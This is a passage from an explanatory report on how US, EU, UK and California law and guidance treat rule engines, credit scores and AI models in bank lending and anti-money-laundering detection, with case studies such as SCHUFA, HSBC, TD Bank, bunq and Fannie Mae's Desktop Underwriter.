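The fullest federal guidance so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November for its examiners. The title uses an executive order's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI systems. It has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out.

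The framework sorts systems by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technique. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Under this approach, a six-rule program that pays out Nora's loan without review deserves more attention than a language model that drafts her letter for an employee to check.

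Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several OCC suggestions that suit language models. Banks may adjust the scope and frequency of testing for models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. They may also distinguish between a person who approves each output before it takes effect and one who monitors the system and can step in. The framework creates no enforceable standards and applies only to banks that the OCC supervises.

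### What counts as AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, defines an AI system in Article 3 as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. The Act's introductory text excludes from this definition systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

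Language models and most machine-learning scores infer in this sense. Rule engines are harder to classify, because the same introductory text lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that allow a system to infer. The European Commission tried to clarify the boundary in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. The guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions, along with simple predictions such as using a historical average as a forecast. They include systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis.

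MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI, although people wrote all its rules. The six rules at Nora's bank probably would not, because they carry out a lending policy step by step. Yet the bank's engine, like MYCIN, matches conditions and chains the results together, and the Commission lists both operations among those an expert system may use to reason. An engine that combines hundreds of underwriters' rules of thumb would be a borderline case. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

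It is also unclear whether some credit scores meet the Act's definition of AI. Many lenders use logistic regression, a long-established formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The Commission placed logistic regression outside the definition in a passage about mathematical optimisation. A lender could argue that this exempts its score, but the argument is risky because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and a formula fitted to past loans infers its weights from data.

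The definition doesn't deal directly with rules that people approve but did not write. If a computer learns a short list of rules from past loans, as in Rudin's proposal, the rules are hard to describe as "defined solely by natural persons" even if a committee adopts them. If a language model only translates a committee's sentence into code, people have still defined the content, so the bank would have a stronger case for exclusion, though no court has tested it.

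### Which uses are high-risk, and from when?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes three that matter here:

- assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance
- deciding, for a public authority, who qualifies for essential benefits and services

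The list covers people, not companies, so a model that assesses a manufacturer's loan application falls outside the credit entry. A model that prices car insurance also falls outside that entry. The developer of a high-risk system must document the system, manage its risks, control the quality of its data and design it for human oversight. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to that oversight. A bank that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

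A listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one and poses no significant risk. One example in the Act's introductory text is turning unstructured documents into structured data, so a model that only extracts Nora's start date might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating aspects of their lives such as their finances or reliability. A model that uses the same contract to estimate how stable her income is would therefore be high-risk. An organisation that relies on the exemption must still register its system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping that requirement, but lawmakers kept a lighter version, according to the law firm Freshfields.

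Lawmakers also delayed the high-risk duties. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the duties for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

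Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore avoid the duties by installing a scoring system in November 2027 and leaving it unchanged, but the system would become outdated.

### Data protection law covers decisions by any technique

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies whether a rule, a score or a language model produces a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

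The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to object before it applies. An organisation can make a decision covered by Article 22 only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

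An EU agency that copied Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside the AI Act, because dividing a year's income by 26 is basic data processing. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if the agency sent out debt notices with no human decision. Robodebt suggests that a law aimed only at sophisticated techniques would miss some very harmful systems.

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. Its draft would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make lending easier to automate. The proposal is part of a separate data package that was still under negotiation in July 2026. Freshfields expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

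### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Often one company calculates an automated score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

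The Hesse data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice. In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. Creating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

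The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have asked the bank to explain the logic, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her.

The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. If underwriters at one lender review 1,000 applicants whom a bureau has scored as poor risks and refuse 980, the score very likely counts as the decision. If underwriters at another lender refuse 550 of 1,000 such applicants after checking income and employment, the bureau has a much better argument that the underwriters decided. But the refusal rate alone can't settle the question, because independent underwriters may agree with an accurate score. A better test is to compare decisions on similar applicants with different scores, or to have underwriters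 assess some files without seeing the score.

The ruling also means that the bureau needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22, which is a problem because it usually has no contract with the applicant. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German law on scoring provided a valid basis, and the Court of Justice left that court to check whether it did.

If Nora's bank calculates her score itself and automatically declines anyone below 600, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling. The answer is less clear if the bank sends low scores to an underwriter. The information gap that worried the Court is absent, because one company holds both the score and the file. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on whether the underwriter really makes the decision. EU data protection authorities advised in 2018 that oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence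 to change the outcome. An underwriter who has 20 seconds per file and never departs from the score would probably not meet that standard.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what must the explanation contain?

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to judge that she couldn't afford it. The agency resisted explaining its method in detail, citing trade secrets.

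The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law can't rule out access in advance.

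Rules make this kind of explanation easy. Suppose Nora's other debts cost her $1,200 a month instead of $900. With the new loan she would pay $1,650, or 41.25% of her income, which is over the 40% ceiling, so the bank would refuse her. The bank could tell her that she would have met the ceiling if her monthly payments had been $50 lower.

With a score, the bank can change one fact about the applicant at a time and recalculate. It might find that ten more months in her job would raise her score from 585 to 606, enough to pass the 600 threshold. This works for an opaque model as well as a readable one. The bank still has to choose which changes to report, because a change such as being 45 years old would also have let her pass but is no use to her.

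If a language model reads the whole file, the reason it gives for refusing Nora is only more generated text, but the Court asked for the principles actually applied. The bank could change a fact and run the model again, but a different answer might be due to chance. If the model approves her original file in 30 runs out of 100 and an otherwise identical file with a longer job tenure in 80 out of 100, tenure clearly affects the model's decisions. A single approval of the second file would show very little. The ruling doesn't forbid such a model, but the bank would need repeated tests like these to support its explanation.

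The AI Act adds another right to an explanation for decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. A person significantly affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human, such as an underwriter, made the final decision.

### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people without meeting one of the old exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

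The UK Parliament defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This raises a question similar to the one in SCHUFA, although that ruling doesn't bind UK courts. The definition and the profiling requirement apply whether a system uses rules or an AI model, and the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

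UK bank supervision distinguishes models from rules less sharply than SR 26-2 does. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, published in 2023, also covers methods based on mathematical theories and those with qualitative outputs. The PRA asks banks to consider applying similar controls to complex decision rules that aren't models but materially affect the business. A large rule engine that approves mortgages would therefore merit testing at a UK bank, even if the largest US banks could leave it off their lists of models.

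From 1 January 2027, rules under California's consumer privacy law cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only if they don't replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

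The law would therefore cover a landlord whose spreadsheet automatically rejects anyone who would spend over 40% of their income on rent, if the business is large enough. The landlord would have to give notice before using the system, explain its logic on request, and either let applicants opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Nora's bank could use the same 40% limit and be largely exempt, because the privacy law excludes personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. Federal rules on telling applicants why they were refused credit would still apply to all her bank's designs.

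### Three designs under each law

The table covers a case in which a large bank decides on a personal loan like Nora's with no human review. A machine-learning model produces the score, and people wrote all the rules.

| Law or guidance | Rules alone | Rules using a score | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | Outside, though statistically tuned rules are uncertain | Score inside | Outside, but general risk controls apply |
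| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably not an AI system | High-risk | High-risk |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Needs an exception and safeguards | Same, and an outside supplier of the score may be covered too | Same, with a harder explanation to give |
| UK data protection law | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | Technique covered, but most bank loan data exempt | Same | Same |

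If the bank replaced the score with a language model, SR 26-2 would no longer cover its lending decision, but the AI Act would still class that decision as high-risk. A bank that operates in both the US and the EU therefore gains little from choosing a technique to suit the US guidance.

If the bank added an underwriter who genuinely decided each case, it would fall outside Article 22 and its UK and Californian counterparts, but the first two rows would not change. A score is still a model under SR 26-2 whoever acts on it, and a system that profiles loan applicants is still high-risk under the AI Act even if a person makes every final decision.

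## Has AI replaced rules in money-laundering detection?

At HSBC, a machine-learning model has replaced rules as the main way of finding suspicious customers. Most other large banks have kept their rules and added models. In both arrangements, models now help determine which customers are reviewed, but people normally decide whether to report a customer to the authorities.

### From a rule to a report

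American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. This is a defining rule, because a deposit of $10,500 generally needs a report even if the money is legitimate. Criminals often split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid being reported. A bank might therefore add a rule that raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 in a month. This second rule is a proxy for the intention to avoid a report, which the bank can't observe.

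Amira owns a restaurant and deposits about $9,000 in takings every Monday, so a rule flags her account. An analyst sees card payments and wages typical of a busy restaurant and closes the alert. If the payments had looked unusual for a restaurant, the analyst would have opened a case. An investigator would then have gone through months of payments, perhaps asked Amira for invoices, and decided whether to file a suspicious activity report. A US bank must file one if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

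A gang that sends 20 people to deposit $2,000 each never triggers the rule. The bank could lower the threshold to catch them, but it would then flag many more shopkeepers.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are laundering money. Its rules flag 10,000 customers, including 400 of the launderers, and miss the other 600. The rules wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest customers (9,600 of 999,000). But there are 999 honest customers for every launderer, so 96% of the alerts that staff investigate are false positives.

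The bank then trains a model on past cases. The model flags 4,000 customers, of whom 800 are launderers, so staff find one launderer for every five investigations. A model can do better than the rule because it weighs many facts together, such as whether Amira's cash deposits are in proportion to her card sales.

If the bank runs both systems and investigates every alert, it has more work than before. Even with the greatest possible overlap, staff would have to investigate 10,400 customers, because the model finds at least 400 launderers that the rules miss. The table assumes that both systems flag the same 320 launderers and the same 600 honest customers.

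| Arrangement | Customers to investigate | Launderers among them | Honest customers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Both, every alert investigated | 13,080 | 880 | 12,200 |
| Rules raise alerts, model closes those it doesn't also flag | 920 | 320 | 600 |
| Model alone | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 |

The number of investigations falls only when the model can overrule the rules. If the model closes alerts, it dismisses 9,080 of the 10,000 before anyone looks at them, so it decides those customers' cases even though no rule has changed. The "Fail-Safe Union" from the St. Gallen catalogue can't reduce the workload, because under it one check can't cancel another's alert.

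The bank could keep a person in charge by using the model only to sort alerts. If a full investigation takes an hour and a quick check takes five minutes, staff could investigate the 920 shared alerts fully and check the other 9,080 quickly. That would take about 1,677 hours instead of 10,000. But an analyst who spends five minutes on an alert marked as unimportant may just accept the model's rating.

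Relying on the model alone would find 480 launderers whom the rules miss and lose 80 whom the rules catch. This is a good exchange but exposes the bank to criticism. If one of the 80 later appears in a criminal trial, an examiner can point to the alert that the old system would have raised. Under the old system, there would have been no such evidence about the other 480, because nobody would have known about them. A cautious compliance officer therefore has a reason to run both systems, even though this creates the most work.

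A real bank also doesn't know how many launderers it has. In the example, 120 escape both systems, or about one in 8,200 unflagged customers, so a random check of 1,000 of those customers would probably find none. Banks instead tend to measure the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report. These reports record suspicions, and the bank often never finds out whether a crime took place. A model trained on them learns what investigators have found suspicious before, which may not include the newest forms of laundering.

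### What HSBC replaced

HSBC first combined AI with its rules, using a model to score the rules' output and determine whether a person should investigate it. It then made the technology behind that score its core detection system, which it now uses across its transactional banking. Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, described this change at a 2025 conference, according to O’Donogue in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*.

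The new system, Dynamic Risk Assessment, uses a Google product called AML AI. Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, a profile for an award from the research firm Celent, gives the following timeline:

- 2019: HSBC tests the idea on Google's cloud.
- Second half of 2020: The models produce their first detection results.
- Second half of 2021: The system goes live for personal customers in the UK.
- First half of 2022: UK commercial customers follow.
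- Second half of 2022: The system goes live in Mexico and Singapore.

HSBC required tests in each country to show that the model outperformed the existing system before it could go live there. Katkov doesn't say how HSBC measured performance, which matters because a model can find more launderers overall and still miss some that the rules catch.

Cloud computing also made the checks faster. Every month, HSBC re-examines two years of UK activity, covering 8 billion transactions in 63 million accounts. The old system took about a month to do this, so its results were weeks old when staff received them. The new one takes a few days. It follows money between accounts, which has helped HSBC find networks of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It also detected misuse of business loans, although nobody had built a model to look for it.

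HSBC reports in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positive cases. Google's 2023 launch announcement instead reported that alerts fell by more than 60%. In the invented example, finding twice as many launderers with 60% fewer false positives would leave 4,640 alerts, a drop of 54%, while a 60% drop in alerts would leave 4,000, as with the model in the table.

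All these figures come from HSBC or its supplier. Neither the award profile nor the bank's own page gives the number of alerts before and after the change, so outsiders can't check the percentages. Ranatunga said HSBC now finds more than twice as many cases that lead to suspicious activity reports. That is good evidence that investigators find the new alerts more useful, but it isn't a count of crimes.

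Part of HSBC's improvement may also have come from replacing neglected rules. In December 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018, including failures to test and update the rules' settings properly. A fair test would compare the model with rules that staff had recently retuned on the same data.

HSBC has nonetheless replaced its rules for choosing whom to investigate, though it still has to follow defining rules such as sanctions lists.

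### Banks that kept their rules

HSBC was unusual. Katkov found that, by 2023, banks were increasingly adding machine learning to their rules, but larger banks were not replacing those rules outright, particularly in their main lines of business. One example of this approach is United Overseas Bank in Singapore, which reported in a 2018 white paper with the consultancy Deloitte that a machine-learning pilot had cut false positives in transaction monitoring by 40% and increased correct alerts by 5%.

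*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graph Features* (Eddin and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest figures on letting a model close alerts. Most of the team worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They used a real bank's data to train a model that scored rule alerts, partly by each customer's links to other accounts. The model could remove 80% of false positives while keeping over 90% of the correct alerts. If the bank in the example used such a model, its 10,000 alerts would fall to about 2,280, and it would miss up to 40 of the 400 launderers its rules had caught. It would catch no new launderers, because a model that only filters alerts can't find customers the rules never flagged.

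Independent studies are rare, partly because suspicious activity reports are confidential. One of the closest to independent is *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), in which Jullum and colleagues at the Norwegian Computing Center worked with staff from Norway's largest bank. Their model outperformed the bank's existing approach. They also found that a model should be trained on ordinary transactions and alerts that staff had closed, as well as reported cases. A model trained only on alerts learns only about customers the bank's old rules selected, who differ from customers in general.

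This evidence supports using models to find suspicious customers, but it comes mainly from banks and suppliers that chose what to publish, and a bank has little reason to announce a failed pilot.

### TD Bank's outdated rules

Keeping old rules can be dangerous too. On 10 October 2024, TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Department of Justice and regulators. According to the department's *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and Money Laundering Conspiracy Violations* (2024), the bank's monitoring stayed essentially the same from 2014 to 2022, although its own auditors and its regulators repeatedly raised concerns. Executives insisted that the compliance budget not grow from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks increased.

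The larger problem was that most transactions never reached the rules. TD Bank excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a US network for payments such as wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it failed to monitor about 92% of its transactions by volume, worth some $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

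A machine-learning model given the same data would have missed the same transactions, and a bank unwilling to pay for new rules might not have paid to retrain a model either. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI works better than rules, but it shows that leaving old rules unchanged doesn't protect a bank from regulators.

### bunq against the Dutch central bank

The Dutch online bank bunq had a dispute with its regulator, the central bank De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), because bunq wanted to use newer methods. Dutch law requires a bank to determine why each customer wants an account and to check later transactions against what it knows about that customer. DNB expected banks to ask new customers directly.

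bunq instead gave new personal customers a "regular user profile". According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, its limits included an age of 18 to 60, up to 150 payments a month and a maximum balance of €10,000. bunq had used data analysis and AI to work out what its typical customers did, and it asked questions when someone no longer fitted the profile. The method therefore resembled the readable learned rules that Rudin recommends, with AI used to develop the profile and simple limits describing it.

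In July 2019, DNB ordered bunq to change its procedures. bunq appealed, and on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled on each of DNB's findings separately.

| Issue | Tribunal's decision |
|---|---|
| Determining the purpose of an account from data instead of asking | For bunq |
| Monitoring transactions against a shared profile | For bunq |
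| Investigating the source of customers' money | For DNB |
| Identifying the people who ultimately own a customer's business | For DNB |
| Checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers | For DNB |

The tribunal reasoned that the law sets a goal and the bank can choose how to meet it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, bunq could start from a reasoned assumption about a customer as long as it could still assess the risks. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that DNB had failed to show why bunq's data analysis was inadequate for personal customers, or why bunq had to get information from business customers by asking them directly.

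In a press release on the day of the ruling, bunq (2022) called the case a landmark victory for modern technology. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) put first the breaches that the tribunal had upheld, which bunq did not mention. The ruling established that DNB could not reject bunq's method merely because it preferred another one, but did not establish that bunq's models were good at catching launderers.

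bunq had a further success in August 2023, when a Rotterdam court cut two earlier fines by 85% because bunq's failings were less serious than DNB had claimed, according to DutchNews.nl's *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023).

On 6 May 2025, however, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq had not properly followed up on warning signs in four high-risk customer files. The fine did not concern the use of AI. bunq's system raised alerts for several reasons, including a machine-learning score above a threshold and payments involving a high-risk company, but staff often did little with the alerts.

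DNB's full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), describes a flower trader who was expected to move €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months, the customer forecast monthly turnover of about €1.5 million, and much of its incoming money came from Russia and Belarus. An analyst accepted the explanation and recommended clearing the account. The system flagged 66 payments from one Russian company, but DNB found no sign that 57 of them, worth over €3.5 million, had been reviewed.

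The reasons staff did record were sometimes plainly wrong. One note described the payments as "not unusually rounded", although many were for large round sums. Others explained incoming money as spending on items such as office costs and salaries. DNB also found that the monitoring system had missed some striking transactions, so the staff were not solely at fault.

The four files are weak evidence of how common these failures were. DNB had requested 36 files in all, most of them because the customers' data stood out, and bunq called the selection careless. DNB itself used machine learning to choose the first group of personal customers. Its method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits customers into groups at random. An unusual customer tends to end up alone after a few splits, which marks the file as worth examining. DNB's supervisors then made the final choice.

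bunq completed a programme of improvements by the end of 2024. DNB rejected its objection to the fine in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month.

In the invented example, a model that finds 800 launderers is of little use if staff close its alerts without reading them. A bank that replaces its rules should therefore use some of the time it saves to investigate alerts better. It should also check a sample of closed alerts, because a later reviewer cannot test a note such as the "same observations" in the flower trader's file.

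### Sanctions screening

Sanctions leave much less room for a model's judgement. Governments publish lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with, and these lists are defining rules. In the US, a bank can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was dealing with someone on a list.

The uncertain part is whether a customer is the person listed. One way for screening software to score the similarity of two names is to count the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other:

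```
similarity = 1 − (changes / letters in the longer name)

Petrov → Petroff:  2 changes, 1 − 2/7 = 71%
Petrov → Petrova:  1 change,  1 − 1/7 = 86%
```

"Petroff" is another Latin-alphabet spelling of "Petrov", while "Petrova" is the feminine form and probably belongs to someone else. With a threshold of 80%, the software would flag Ms Petrova and miss Mr Petroff. Lowering the threshold to 70% would flag him, but also many more people with unrelated names.

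Language models have learned about naming customs from text, so they may recognise such differences. Federal Reserve staff members Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025). They compared four families of language models with common name-matching methods on names and addresses. Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more true matches.

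The improvement in both measures matters because changing a threshold normally improves one and worsens the other. But the language models were more than 10,000 times slower on average. If a conventional comparison took a tenth of a millisecond, a language model would take more than a second, which is too long for a payment system that has to compare each name with thousands of entries.

Allen and Hatfield therefore proposed a cascade, in which conventional matching handles the easy cases and only uncertain ones go to a language model. The cascade was nearly twice as fast as using the language model for every case, and just as accurate. They expected that slower processes, such as opening an account, could use language models more widely. Their experiment did not involve a bank's live payments, where addresses may be missing and criminals may deliberately alter names.

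In a cascade, the list still determines which payments are flagged, but a language model can decide whether individual payments go through. If the model decides that a possible match is a different person and the payment goes through, its judgement has replaced the investigator's. A bank could let the model clear a match only when a second fact, such as a date of birth, confirms the difference, and send the rest to staff. An exact match on both name and date of birth should still stop the payment, whatever the model concludes.

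### What US regulators allow

US law doesn't require banks to use rules to look for money laundering. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) sets out the existing requirements, often called the four pillars: internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. Banks must also carry out customer due diligence, which includes ongoing monitoring for suspicious transactions. A bank can meet these requirements with rules, a model or both, if the system works and the bank can show that it does.

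In a joint statement in December 2018, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies tried to make it less risky for banks to experiment with AI. The agencies said that if an AI pilot finds suspicious activity that a bank's existing system missed, they will not automatically conclude that the existing system was deficient. This protects the bank in the example when its model finds 480 new launderers, but it doesn't settle what happens if the bank switches off its rules and misses the 80 launderers that only the rules caught.

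The document that lists the four pillars is a proposal to change how regulators judge these programmes. FinCEN issued it in April 2026 and withdrew an earlier proposal from 2024. FinCEN (2026) summarises the change as a shift from "mere technical compliance" to effectiveness, with more resources going to higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, bank regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

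This would make it easier to let a model close alerts. A bank could argue that it had moved staff from reviewing thousands of restaurant owners to reviewing a few hundred customers more likely to be criminals, and a handful of missed cases would be less likely to bring a penalty. But a bank could also use this argument to excuse cuts. Failures on the scale of TD Bank's would presumably still count as serious, but a smaller bank with a poorly tested model might escape attention.

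Two Republican members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, wrote to FinCEN in June asking for a final rule that lets banks use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). FinCEN had not issued one by 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised an event to help banks prepare. If FinCEN keeps to its proposal, a final rule would take effect 12 months after its release, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026). SR 26-2, the guidance on bank models, already applies to the scores, though it isn't enforceable.

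### The banks' position and the EU's conditions

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks that includes HSBC, supports moving away from traditional monitoring. In a 2024 statement on monitoring for suspicious activity, it argued that checking transactions against fixed scenarios produces many alerts of little value, and that banks should look more broadly at customers' behaviour. In 2025 it published a statement on how to make the transition. Its members would benefit from lower costs, but the low success rate of rule alerts supports its argument.

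The group had already published five principles for using AI against financial crime in 2022: legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and openness. Under the accountability principle, a bank remains responsible for decisions that rely on AI even if it bought the system from another company, so HSBC would be responsible if Google's model missed a laundering network.

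The EU has set more specific conditions in its new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, if they meet three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through the customer checks the regulation requires.
- A person must be meaningfully involved in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks someone.
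- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

The exception stops a criminal from using the right to an explanation to find out about an investigation. It also prevents an honest customer like Amira from discovering that a model's mistake led to a report about her, so the bank has to catch such mistakes through its own checks.

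The second condition covers decisions to accept customers as well as decisions to refuse them. bunq won its case under the older Dutch law. A bank that opens accounts automatically may now have to show where a person takes part. The regulation doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough for the thousands of routine applications an online bank receives.

Closing an alert is not one of the decisions that require human involvement. If a model dismisses an alert about a customer, she keeps her account, her transactions go through and the bank checks her no more closely than before. A European bank could therefore let a model close most alerts raised by its rules without human review, but a person would still have to take part in closing a customer's account.

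## How do lenders combine rules, scores and AI?

Large lenders usually put an application through rules and a statistical score, then send unresolved cases to a person. They have introduced AI mainly by using machine-learning models to produce the score, and more recently by using agents to collect and read documents. Because the decision rests on rules, a score or a person's judgment depending on the step, a lender can replace its rules at one step and keep them at the next.

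### The usual sequence

Lenders normally begin by checking eligibility and fraud. Rules exclude applicants under 18, and a fraud check may hold an application until someone confirms the applicant's identity. A credit score then estimates the chance of repayment, and affordability rules, such as the debt ceiling at Nora's bank, limit how much even a low-risk applicant can borrow. The lender sets a price, and an underwriter decides the cases still open.

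Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, assesses loans with a system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). A lender submits an application and a credit report, and DU reports whether Fannie Mae would accept the loan. *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1*, a 2017 Fannie Mae paper, describes two separate checks. A statistical model weighs risk factors such as the down payment and savings, then returns "Approve" or "Refer with Caution". Business rules check the loan against Fannie Mae's policies. If the model approves a loan that breaks a rule, DU returns "Approve/Ineligible", and the lender normally can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae.

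| Step | In Desktop Underwriter | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and fraud | Rules test the loan against policy, and fraud warnings go to the lender | Rules on eligibility, lender's staff on fraud |
| Credit risk | A model weighs the credit report and the other risks of the loan | Model, with a threshold that people set |
| Affordability | A rule bars debt ratios above 50%, and the model judges the rest | Rule above 50%, model below |
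| Pricing | Fannie Mae's price adjustments depend partly on an outside credit score | Price table, though a model supplies the score |
| Referral | The lender may assess some of the loans the model refers by hand | Underwriter, within the rules for manual lending |

Formally, DU only makes a recommendation. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) makes the lender responsible for approving or declining the loan, for the accuracy of the data and for obeying the law, and DU doesn't check legal compliance. But a lender that needs to sell its mortgages has little reason to make one that Fannie Mae won't buy, so DU's recommendation often has more influence than its formal status suggests.

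### Moving a rule into the model

When DU began in 1995, it relied mainly on credit scores. In 2000, Fannie Mae replaced them with its own model, trained on its own loans. After the housing crash, it added simple rules to the model. By early 2017, a borrower whose debt payments took 45% to 50% of income needed the model's approval, savings worth 12 months of mortgage payments, and a loan of no more than 80% of the home's value.

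Fannie Mae had two reasons for not relying on the model alone. The economy had become unusually risky for people with high debts, and lenders had often understated those debts before the crash, which left the model with bad data. By 2017 the data had improved, and Fannie Mae re-estimated the model on 15 years of loans and dropped the extra conditions. Two of Fannie Mae's example loans show the effect.

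| | Loan A | Loan D |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 48% | 48% |
| Loan as a share of home value | 80% | 90% |
| Savings, in months of payments | 6 | 0 |
| Credit score | 740 | 660 |
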